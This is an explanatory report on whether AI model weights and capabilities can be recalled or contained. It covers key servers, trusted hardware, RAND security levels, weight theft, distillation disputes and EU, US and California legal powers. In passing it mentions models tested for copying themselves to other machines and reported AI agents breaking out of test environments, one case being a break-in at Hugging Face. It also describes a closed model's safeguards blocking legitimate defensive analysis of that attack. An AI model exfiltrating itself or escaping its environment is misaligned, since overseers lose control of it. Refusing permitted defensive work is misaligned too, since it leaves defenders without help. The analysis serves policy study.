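Whoever controls the key server can stop every customer's copy. An attacker who broke into the server could withhold all the keys, or could approve a disk image that saves the weights and then send the key to that image. NVIDIA says its design does not cover the threat of a compromised key-release administrator.

If the developer went bankrupt and its key server closed, copies with expiring keys would stop working even though nobody had decided to withdraw them. The developer could leave a spare key with a trustee, but then the trustee could leak it. Publishing the key would keep customers' copies working but make revocation impossible.

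If a model needs regular keys from its developer to keep running, a government that can give the developer orders can also stop the model on a customer's server. During the June suspension of Fable 5, owning the server would not have helped a foreign customer whose model needed a new key from Anthropic every half hour. Such a system would give Anthropic the "kill switch" it told a court it lacks over models the Pentagon has deployed, but a military is unlikely to accept software that a supplier can turn off.

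The developer could reduce its dependence on a single key server by splitting the key into shares. Suppose five organisations in different countries hold one share each, and any three shares unlock the model. A thief would have to steal three shares, and the model would keep working if two of the organisations went bankrupt. But the developer could revoke the model only by persuading three of the five to refuse. If all five shares were necessary, the developer would have to persuade only one organisation, but the bankruptcy of any one would also stop the model from working.

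### Lessons from films and games

Film studios have tried something similar. Programmers broke the encryption on DVDs in 1999, and the studios could not replace the players in millions of homes. Blu-ray's designers therefore made it possible to revoke a player's keys, so that later discs wouldn't play on it. When hackers extracted keys from player software around 2007, the licensing body revoked them. This protected new films until the next leak, but not the copies already in circulation. Similarly, a developer whose weights leak can protect its next model better but can't recover the leaked one.

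Weights should be easier to protect than films in one respect, because a customer can use a model without seeing its weights, whereas a film has to appear on the viewer's screen, where a camera can record it. Recording the screen is more like distillation than copying the weights, since distillation needs only the model's answers.

Online games are closer to split models, because the publisher keeps part of the game on its own servers. When Ubisoft shut down the servers for its racing game *The Crew* in 2024, buyers could no longer play it. Fans later built a replacement server. A missing piece of a large model would probably be harder to rebuild than a game server, but the people who want it might have much more money.

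### What is in use, and what customers give up

Trusted hardware is the only one of these methods in commercial use for frontier models on customers' premises. Google's connected product entered public preview in September 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google's offline product was already generally available. NVIDIA has published a design that other developers can follow, and Cohere sells a hosted service that runs its models in protected machines. The companies market these systems mainly as a way to keep weights and customers' data secret, not to withdraw dangerous models.

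*CryptoTensors*, *AttestLLM*, *Amulet* and the stronger versions of OML are research proposals. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) is also a research proposal, which would tie licensed weights to one device so that nobody can move them to another.

NVIDIA argues that its approach keeps the developer's weights secret and the customer's data private. That is an improvement for a bank that can't send its records to an outside service, but the customer doesn't get the independence of an open-weight model. Google's connected product runs only on one specified Dell server with eight H200 GPUs, and its documentation lists a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The customer can't study the weights, move them to other hardware or keep using them after Google stops responding. Under OML, even fine-tuning would need the owner's approval.

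A model released on these terms is still a closed model, with the customer as one of its hosts. Users who want independence and people with harmful plans can both download Kimi K3 instead.

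## Can a developer keep closed weights and their capabilities from being copied?

A developer can probably keep its weights away from ordinary criminals, but leading developers don't publicly claim that they could stop a government determined to steal them. A model's abilities are harder to protect than its weights, because a rival can train its own model on the answers that customers receive. Even if nobody copies anything, other developers often build models with similar abilities within months.

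### How weights leave a company

A developer can recall a closed model only while everyone who holds the weights will delete them or switch the model off when asked, so a single theft is enough to make recall impossible. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could also remove the safeguards and redistribute the unrestricted model at scale.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 kinds of attack that could help someone steal a model's weights. RAND, a US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts and found real-world precedents for the vast majority of these attacks. Google, Microsoft and several US intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. In one attack, outsiders compromised trade secrets at Google and other leading US companies by sending deceptive messages to chosen targets.

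Insiders may be able to copy the weights without breaking in. RAND's experts generally agreed that employees are a significant risk, but they disagreed about how many should have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, says that weights are sometimes still on researchers' laptops.

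Partners and cloud hosts may also hold copies of the weights, and a developer's own security achieves little if one of them protects its copy poorly. Meta gave LLaMA only to approved researchers but lost control of it within a week. Trusted hardware can reduce this risk by hiding the weights from the partner that runs them.

A government might also demand a copy of the weights. RAND mostly considered foreign governments that steal weights in secret, but it warned that weights are much harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services use state power within their own borders. Locks and encryption don't help much if the state can order the company to provide access.

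Evaluators also test whether AI models could copy themselves to other machines, which would be another way for weights to escape.

The risk of theft builds up over time. If a thief had a 5% chance of success each year, and the years were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be 23% over five years and 40% over ten. A developer that keeps an old model has to guard it for as long as a stolen copy could do harm.

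The size of frontier models helps defenders. A one-terabyte model would take more than 11 days to copy out over a connection limited to one megabyte per second, which gives the security team time to notice. RAND recommends that developers facing state attackers enforce such a limit in hardware, although some of its experts doubted that this would work or thought it would interfere with legitimate use.

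### RAND's five security levels

RAND defined five security levels by the attackers that a system could probably stop. Each level adds to the measures of the level below.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login and basic access controls |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Weights stored only on servers, and outside security reviews |
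| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them harder |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, and four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Stored weights on a completely isolated network, and eight independent layers |

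In 2024, RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". A hosted model has to answer customers over a network, so its developer can't isolate every copy. RAND's experts disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

In May 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) set out a first version of a standard for reaching the top level, drawing on US government rules for facilities that handle secret intelligence. The standard gives developers a target, but in July *AI Security Priorities* still described securing weights against top-tier attackers as one of the hardest problems in AI security.

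### What developers say about their own level

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), is meant to protect against criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, the company's own employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It doesn't cover a state that develops a new kind of attack to get into Anthropic. The standard roughly corresponds to RAND's SL3.

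Anthropic expected to need a higher standard later to protect against states. When it revised its safety policy in February 2026, it argued that some of its earlier commitments made sense only if other companies matched them, because otherwise it might fall behind, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new policy keeps the ASL-3 measures and names SL4 in its recommendations for the industry. Those recommendations don't commit any one company to a date.

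OpenAI and Google don't appear to have said which of RAND's security levels they meet. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk said that developers' levels are not publicly stated anywhere, and gave only a personal estimate. Developers have a good reason not to describe their defences in full, since that would help attackers. But a government needs more than the developer's word before it relies on a model staying closed, and an independent inspector could check the defences without publishing them.

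### How distillation copies abilities

Someone who can't steal a model may still be able to distill it. A basic version works like this:

1. The rival collects a large set of prompts, such as programming tasks.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, along with any reasoning the teacher shows.
3. It discards bad answers, for instance by checking whether the code runs.
4. It trains the student to predict the remaining answers one token at a time.

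In the last step, the rival adjusts the student's weights to make this sum as small as possible:

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t in the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student assigns to that token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. If the student assigns the teacher's token a probability of 10%, that token adds 2.3 to the sum. Once training raises the probability to 50%, the token adds only 0.69. Over millions of answers, the student learns to write what the teacher would have written.

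The teacher model can also grade the student model's own outputs, and the student is then trained on the grades. Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about companies that secretly distill somebody else's model.

The rival still needs chips and a reasonably capable student model. The student learns little about subjects that the prompts don't cover, although general skills can carry over to them. Anthropic (2026) says that in its own research, distilled models became more useful for dangerous work in biology and computer security even when the saved answers contained little about those subjects, but it gave no figures. The claim is plausible because people who get better at planning and checking their work tend to do better in many fields, and the same could be true of a model.

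A student model can easily end up without its teacher's safeguards. The teacher's filters run on its developer's servers, so the student doesn't get them. The student could learn to refuse requests if its training data included the teacher's refusals, but a rival looking for useful answers would probably remove those.

### Why a shutdown doesn't reach the student

A student model trained on a teacher model's answers has its own weights and doesn't need the teacher after training. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used answers from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 to help train three versions of its Qwen models. If Anthropic deleted both Opus models, the Qwen models would work as before, and Alibaba could still use them to train other models.

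Shutting down a model does stop a company that only relays requests to it. Anthropic says that Moonshot AI relayed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own Kimi models. If Anthropic had switched Claude off, Moonshot would have had no more answers to relay.

If someone trains an open-weight model on a closed model's outputs, nobody can recall the abilities it copies. The closed model's developer might keep its own weights perfectly secure, but strangers could still download a model with many of the same abilities.

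### The dispute over Chinese models

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies and gave counts for five.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
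| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.AI | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, and Alibaba accounts for four-fifths of them. Not every exchange became a training example. Z.AI used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected, and Alibaba also had Claude help build its research software. But the counts for three of the companies cover less than three weeks each, and Anthropic says fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected can improve a model significantly.

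Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Anthropic has an obvious interest in the accusation, because it sells the product that it says these companies copied and, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported, has asked the US government for protection. But it can see its own traffic, and it reported in February that account data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

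In July, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3 and of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to Stan (2026), in *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*. The NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the distillation claim in September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

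Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. That could be true even if Moonshot also distilled Claude. China's commerce ministry argued that the accusation did not account for the very short interval between the American and Chinese releases. It also called the accusation a double standard, saying that many US companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation of the statement with a short commentary, notes that the ministry flatly denied the distillation while arguing that the practice is common in both countries. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called the September accusations groundless, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026).

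The ministry has a point that the practice is common. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models.

The timing argument is strongest against the claim about Fable. Because of the suspension, Fable 5 had been open to the public for fewer than 20 days when Moonshot introduced K3 on July 16. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the last stage of training, but they can hardly account for most of K3's abilities. A short interval doesn't rule out distillation, though, because a developer can switch to a new model quickly. When Anthropic released one during MiniMax's earlier campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

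Anthropic's own account gives little support to the claim about Fable. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) says in its overview that only one distillation case involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model, and the only case study that mentions an attempt on Fable is about Z.AI. Most of the requests that Moonshot relayed went to Opus. The agencies may have unpublished evidence, but their advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, even though OpenAI didn't launch GPT-5 until August 2025.

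Moonshot probably trained on Claude's answers, and it could have used older Claude models for many months before Fable existed. It is much less clear that Fable in particular made K3 possible. Nobody outside Moonshot can say how good K3 would have been without any distillation, because finding out would require training the same model again without the copied answers.

### Do countermeasures work?

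Anthropic looks for networks of linked accounts, blocks requests that look like distillation and asks some users to verify their identity. Claude also summarises its reasoning instead of showing it in full, which makes saved answers less useful for training.

Reuters found signs in November that such measures were having an effect. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, people familiar with the companies said that safeguards against distillation had helped delay Z.AI's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, and had also slowed Moonshot. The sources were anonymous, and new US limits on computing power were also expected to cause delays. Still, the reported slowdown suggests that Moonshot had benefited from Claude's answers. The report is some of the best evidence that distillation mattered to these companies, because it doesn't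 come from Anthropic or the US government.

The companies have kept releasing models, including Z.AI's GLM-5.4 in November and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot has also begun distilling models from Google and Meta, one of the sources said. Earlier in the year, Z.AI gave up on copying Fable's cybersecurity abilities and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it thought their safeguards were weaker. One developer's defences therefore achieve much less if a comparable model is easier to copy.

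Stronger defences can also hurt honest customers. The US agencies suggest that developers quietly give suspected distillers worse answers or send them to a weaker model, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 5,000 belong to distillers. A detector that catches 95% of the distillers and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other accounts would flag 4,750 distillers and about 10,000 honest customers. Those customers would get worse answers without knowing why. Asking flagged customers to verify their identity seems fairer, since the honest ones could clear up the mistake.

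Keeping a model from the public protects it better. Anthropic said in September that it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use. But restricting access also denies the model to nearly everyone who would use it well, and reduces the developer's revenue.

### Rediscovery and the lag behind closed models

Even if a developer stopped all theft and distillation, its rivals could still read published research, hire experienced staff and run their own experiments. Methods are also harder to guard than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some valuable ideas can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Sometimes a rival's researchers can work out the details themselves once they learn that an approach works.

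The lag between closed and open-weight models roughly indicates how long an ability stays exclusive, whether rivals copy it or develop it themselves. In June 2026, the security specialists who objected to Fable 5's suspension said Chinese open-weight models were months behind. OpenAI's biology tests showed a similar lag in 2025. The company released o3 in April, and four months later its fine-tuned version of gpt-oss-120b roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's tests. Because OpenAI made both models, this comparison is weak evidence of how quickly a rival could have caught up.

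The lag also depends on the capability. There was no lag in finding the software flaws in Amazon's report, which Kimi K2.7 also found, but Mythos 5 was still exceptional at harder attacks. Comparisons between released models leave out whatever the leading developers have not released.

Slower releases would make the lag longer. If an open-weight developer releases a model d months behind the frontier and its next model T months later, the lag grows from d to d + T between releases and averages d + T/2. If d is three months, the average lag is six months with a release every six months, and nine months with a release every 12. Reuters' sources said that Moonshot expected its interval between major releases to stretch from six months to 12 or more if it lost access to overseas computing power. Releases from other open-weight developers and smaller updates such as Kimi K3.1 Pro would offset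 some of the added lag.

The lag also limits what a withdrawal can achieve. If open-weight models trail by six months, withdrawing a closed model two months after its release keeps similar abilities from the public for about four more months. That could be long enough to fix known software flaws, but probably not to develop and distribute a new vaccine.

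## What can governments and courts order?

Governments and courts can order a developer to shut down a hosted model, which the developer can usually do within hours. They can also stop a developer from publishing weights, forbid companies to host a model, or make a company delete its own copies. These orders have little effect on a copy whose holder nobody can identify. The European Union has an explicit legal power to have a model recalled, but even that power is directed at the model's developer.

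### The EU's power to recall a model

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, distinguishes models from AI systems, the products that companies build around them, such as chatbots. The European Commission's *Article 3* gives the law's definitions. Withdrawal of a system is any measure meant to keep it from reaching the market, and recall is any measure meant to get it back from its deployers, take it out of service or disable it. Deployers are the people and organisations that use a system, other than for personal, non-professional purposes.

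Both definitions depend on a measure's aim, so a recall that misses some copies is still a recall in law. Switching off a hosted model for businesses that already use it might also count as a recall, even though no one returns any weights.

*Article 93*, in a separate part of the law, lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, request that a provider, usually the developer, "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The law defines recall only for systems. The Commission would presumably apply that definition to models too, but a provider could dispute what a recall requires. On a strict reading, the definition wouldn't cover a copy on a hobbyist's laptop, because a hobbyist is not a deployer.

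The Commission can enforce a "request" under Article 93 by fining a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores it. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million.

Article 93 requires only that a recall be "necessary and appropriate". Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said on September 11, 2026 that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission may first hold talks with the provider and can accept binding commitments to reduce a risk instead of ordering a recall.

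Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the law. It can also demand access to a model's weights and to the machines that host it.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against model providers since August 2, 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not change the start date for these powers. Providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to meet their obligations. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b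 does not qualify for this extra time because it was published three days after the cutoff.

The Commission has used these powers cautiously so far. A spokesperson said in early December that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic only requests for information, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Bloomberg's sources expect formal proceedings against both companies by January. The cases are about AI agents that broke out of test environments, so they may not show much about how the Commission would recall a released model.

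The Commission's AI Office, which does this work, has about 125 staff. According to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, it also needed months to get access to Anthropic's Mythos for testing after the US export order. One government's attempt to contain a model can therefore keep another from examining it.

### Applying the EU power before and after publication

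Suppose the Commission asks for the withdrawal of Larch, the hypothetical lock-opening model, while its developer still hosts it. The developer can refuse connections and customers from the EU and have its cloud hosts do the same. Some users will disguise their location, but most will lose access. Location is much easier to check than nationality, so the developer could keep serving the rest of the world, which Anthropic felt unable to do in June. Commission staff could check compliance by trying to use the service.

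Now suppose the request arrives after 40,000 people have downloaded Larch, 8,000 of them in the EU. The developer can close its download page and ask the holders it knows about to delete their files. Even if all 8,000 EU holders deleted theirs, 32,000 copies would remain outside the EU, and anyone in the EU could download one of those the next day.

Article 93 gives the Commission power over people who hold the copies only if they are providers themselves. Fine-tuning Larch usually wouldn't make someone a provider, because under Commission guidelines from 2025, a person who modifies a model normally becomes a provider only by using more than about a third of the computing power used in the original training. National authorities can order the withdrawal or recall of unlawful AI systems, so a company selling an app built on Larch might have to withdraw it, but a person running Larch privately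 has no product to withdraw.

Recital 112 of the EU's AI Act, part of the law's explanatory introduction, warns that after an open-source release, compliance measures "may be more difficult to implement", as quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu. According to the European Commission's *Recital 104*, an open licence doesn't excuse the provider from complying if the model poses a systemic risk, meaning one serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. After release, though, a developer can only take measures that are still within its control.

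Since December 2, 2026, a newer EU rule has banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, including general systems that lack adequate safeguards against it. If users get around the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system. The European Parliament and Council give open-source release as an example. A developer that has published its weights can therefore probably comply with less correction afterwards than the host of a closed model.

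*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also emphasises safeguards and documentation before release, because open-weight models are so hard to monitor afterwards. For these models, the power to order interim measures is probably more useful than the power to order a recall. Moonshot AI hosted Kimi K3 for 11 days before publishing its weights, and an order during that time could have been far more useful than one afterwards, but the Commission's powers did not take effect until six days after the weights came out.

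### US export control over a hosted model

The US government had no recall law it could use against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, so it used export control. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of technology with both civilian and military uses, either through a general rule or by writing to one company. The department sent Anthropic a letter, as it had done with Nvidia in 2022 to restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

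The "deemed export" rule, which extended the order to foreigners inside the United States, normally excludes permanent residents. To apply the rule precisely, a host would therefore have to check immigration status as well as citizenship.

Anthropic's customers could have been affected too. A company might connect Fable 5 to an internal tool that its foreign employees use, even if those employees have no Anthropic accounts. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that such indirect access could also be a deemed export, and advised companies to find every program that might send requests to the models.

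It is debatable whether using a hosted model is an export, because the user gets answers and the weights stay where they are. In guidance going back to 2009, the department had treated renting out computing power as a service that its export rules did not cover. The department could reply that a model's answers may contain controlled technology, such as working attack code. The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted only 18 days, which left little time for a court to settle the question.

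### Why published weights mostly escape export control

US export rules generally don't apply to published technology and software. A file counts as published if the public can get it, for instance from an open website, without restrictions on passing it on. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, sending them to a foreigner normally needs no licence. The original LLaMA probably didn't count as published at first, because Meta gave it only to approved researchers and did not let them share it.

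The government took the same approach in a rule specifically for weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration announced controls on the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but exempted models with published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

Under the exemption, export controls can restrict a closed model that only its developer holds, but not an equally capable model that anyone can download. Requiring a licence for a file that is already on computers all over the world would mostly burden the people who obey the rule, although exempting the file seems backwards if the aim is to contain dangerous abilities.

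The department could narrow the exemption. In 2020, it kept control over certain computer files for making guns with 3D printers, even when somebody had posted them online. A similar exception for dangerous weights would give it grounds to act against an American who posted them, but it still couldn't retrieve the copies.

A rule against publishing weights would probably face a free speech challenge. In 1999, a federal appeals court panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who objected to needing a licence to publish encryption code. The court later withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules. Weights are harder to defend as speech than code that programmers write and read, so the case is a limited guide.

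Export law also does little to stop Americans from using a Chinese model. The Commerce Department put Zhipu, now called Z.AI, on its Entity List. Yet two major AI coding platforms, Cursor and Windsurf, have integrated Zhipu's models, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. The listing may make it harder for Zhipu to buy chips, but it doesn't forbid American companies from downloading what Zhipu has published.

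China could stop developers such as Moonshot from publishing their next models by adding model weights to its list of restricted technology exports. The US cannot do this directly. Since 2020, the list has included the kind of recommendation software that TikTok uses, which gave Beijing a say over any sale of the app. Beijing evidently did not stop Moonshot from releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, and a later rule would not bring that model back either.

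### Proposals to block unsafe releases

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed giving the US government a standing power to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*. This power would give the government a clearer basis for acting than it had against Fable 5. It would also help with open-weight models, as long as they were tested before publication.

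White House adviser David Sacks argued after the launch of Kimi K3 that federal approval would slow American companies while their Chinese rivals ignored it. He is right that US rules have limited reach, since a US agency can't forbid a laboratory in Beijing to publish a model. But that doesn't justify letting an American developer publish a dangerous model if no comparable Chinese model exists. His argument is stronger when an equally capable model is already available.

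Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes testing American and Chinese models alike for risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. A model would have to pass before entering the US market, and the government could withdraw it if later tests found a flaw. China already requires developers to submit models to its internet regulator before offering them to the Chinese public, but the checks focus on political content.

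Withdrawing a hosted model after a failed test would work much as it did in June. Withdrawing an open-weight model would mean closing American hosting services and download pages, so the government would have to rely mostly on tests before release. A Chinese developer could also skip the tests, publish the weights anyway and lose only its official access to the US market.

### What a ban on Chinese models could reach

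US officials suggested several ways to restrict Chinese models after K3's release, including emergency economic powers, a ban on government use, disclosure rules and warning letters from regulators. The Commerce Department could also use its programme for reviewing foreign technology in US communications networks to bar American companies from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to services in China.

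The department has used the programme in two ways that could serve as precedents. In June 2024, it banned antivirus software from a single company, the Russian firm Kaspersky. In January 2025, it restricted a whole category, connected-vehicle technology from suppliers under Chinese or Russian control. A ban naming Moonshot would be quicker to write, but a category rule would be harder to evade by setting up a new company.

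The Kaspersky ban stopped new sales in July 2024 and updates that September, but people who kept using the software faced no penalty. Antivirus software soon becomes much less useful without updates because it can't recognise new threats. K3 works without updates from Moonshot, so a similar ban would have much less effect on copies people already have.

A hosting ban could still cut off many of K3's American users, because few of them can run such a large model themselves. There are few cloud companies, and they advertise the models they sell, so officials could check compliance by reading their catalogues.

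Restrictions are even easier to apply to government agencies, because agencies choose what they buy. Agencies could also require contractors to certify that they don't use certain models, but a contractor might not know that one of its software suppliers used a Chinese model to write some of the code.

Ordinary companies that run a model on their own servers are harder to check. Most large companies would probably obey a ban, because an employee could report them and the penalties might be severe. A small company could run a renamed derivative with little chance of anyone noticing. Officials could also do little about private individuals, or about hosts in countries that hadn't joined the ban.

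Congress has barred presidents from using emergency economic powers to restrict imports of "informational materials" such as books and films. Judges relied partly on that exception when they blocked restrictions on TikTok in 2020. Moonshot's defenders could argue that model weights are informational materials too, though it isn't clear that a court would agree.

*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests that if a rival unlawfully copies a company's model, the company should complain to the International Trade Commission, a US agency that can block infringing imports. But in 2015, a federal appeals court held in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* that the agency's power covers physical goods, not files sent electronically. Unless Congress or the courts change that, the agency could stop a hard drive containing K3 at the border but not a download of the same weights.

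A ban could also hurt people who defend computer systems. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the site tried to use a closed American model to help analyse the attack, but the model's safeguards treated the request as hacking and blocked it. According to Just Security, Hugging Face then did the work with Z.AI's GLM 5.2, which it ran on its own machines.

*Test, Standardize, Restrict* recommends publishing test results before imposing restrictions, because a ban without evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies. That seems sensible for restrictions on hosting models that are already public, since few additional copies would become irretrievable during a few weeks of testing. Waiting to restrict a model is riskier if nobody has published it yet.

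### California's vetoed shutdown duty

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from starting to train a large model until they could promptly carry out a "full shutdown." Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month. It would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost over $100 million, as well as some derivatives.

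Much of the dispute was about copies outside the developer's control. The original wording could be read as covering every copy and derivative of a model, a duty that no developer of an open-weight model could have met. Legislators then narrowed the duty to training and to the models and derivatives that the developer controlled.

Even after the change, Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, argued in *Fortune* in August 2024 that programmers would hesitate to build on downloaded models if they feared somebody might delete them. The shutdown duty no longer covered downloaded copies, so this objection was weaker than it had been against the original wording.

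Critics had a better argument against the bill's requirement that developers take reasonable care to keep their models, including derivatives made by others, from causing catastrophic harm. Although a company had no duty to shut down copies held by strangers, it might have decided not to publish weights for fear of being sued over what those strangers did with them.

The narrower duty was feasible, but it applied only to the models that are easiest to stop. A developer could have complied when it published its weights, yet been unable to shut down the copies people then downloaded. The bill would still have required developers to plan how to stop training and hosted services, and to consider whether a sudden shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

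Newsom objected mainly that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous and that the law might give the public a false sense of security. In 2025 he signed a different law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but has no shutdown requirement.

### Orders to delete a model

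US regulators have ordered companies to delete models, usually because the companies trained them on data they shouldn't have used. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about the app's face recognition feature and used some of their photos to develop face recognition technology.

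The final order gave Everalbum 90 days to delete any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos, and required a sworn statement that it had done so. Such an order depends heavily on the company's honesty. Lying in a sworn statement is a crime, and an investigator can look for traces in backups and records, but neither the statement nor an investigation can prove that no employee kept a copy.

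The FTC went further in a 2023 settlement with Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain that had used face recognition to look for shoplifters. Rite Aid had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed with them, and direct third parties to do the same. Directing third parties could work because Rite Aid knew which companies had received its data. Moonshot can't send the same instruction to everyone who has downloaded K3.

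Some orders include exceptions for technical difficulty. Andrews writes in *What the proposed Anthropic copyright settlement could mean for AI data deletion* that the FTC required Ring, a maker of home cameras, to delete face recordings and the products of training on them unless this was technically infeasible. If a company can't separate the effect of certain data from the rest of a model, it may have to destroy the whole model. A company that keeps good records of its training data has a better chance of retraining the model without the data in question.

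Copyright law could lead to similar orders. US courts can order the destruction of infringing copies and of articles used to make them. In August 2025, Anthropic proposed to settle a lawsuit by authors for $1.5 billion and to delete the pirated books it had downloaded. The agreement did not require it to delete any version of Claude. The judge had already ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on the authors' works but had violated their rights by keeping a library of pirated copies.

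Courts have disagreed about whether a model's weights are a copy of the works it was trained on. In November 2025, London's High Court ruled in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that an image model was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures. A week later, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics that they could reproduce. An order to destroy weights for copyright infringement would be much easier to justify on the Munich court's view.

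Under US federal rules, even a well-founded injunction binds only the parties to a case, their employees and agents, and people who have notice of the order and actively work with them. If a court ordered Larch's developer to delete the model, the order would not normally bind a stranger who had downloaded it months earlier. The claimant would have to find that person and bring another case, perhaps in another country.

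### Who is bound, and how anyone can check

| Measure | Who is bound | Which copies it reaches | How officials can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU withdrawal or recall | The model's provider | Its hosted services in the EU, and other copies only if the holders cooperate | Try the service, demand records or inspect the hosting machines |
| US export order, as used in June 2026 | The developer, and possibly customers who pass on access | Copies that the developer and its cloud hosts run, but normally not published weights | Review accounts, though nationality is hard to verify |
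| Power to block unsafe releases (proposed) | Developers within the government's jurisdiction | Every copy, if the order comes before release | Test the model and watch for its publication |
| US ban on hosting Chinese models (proposed) | American cloud companies | Copies they run for customers | Read their catalogues and audit them |
| Ban on government use (proposed) | Agencies and perhaps their contractors | Copies used in public work | Require certificates and inspect suppliers |
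| SB 1047 shutdown duty (vetoed) | Developers of the largest models | Copies and derivatives the developer controls | Audit the developer |
| Deletion order | The company named, and sometimes recipients it can identify | The company's own copies and those it can trace | Require sworn statements and search its systems |

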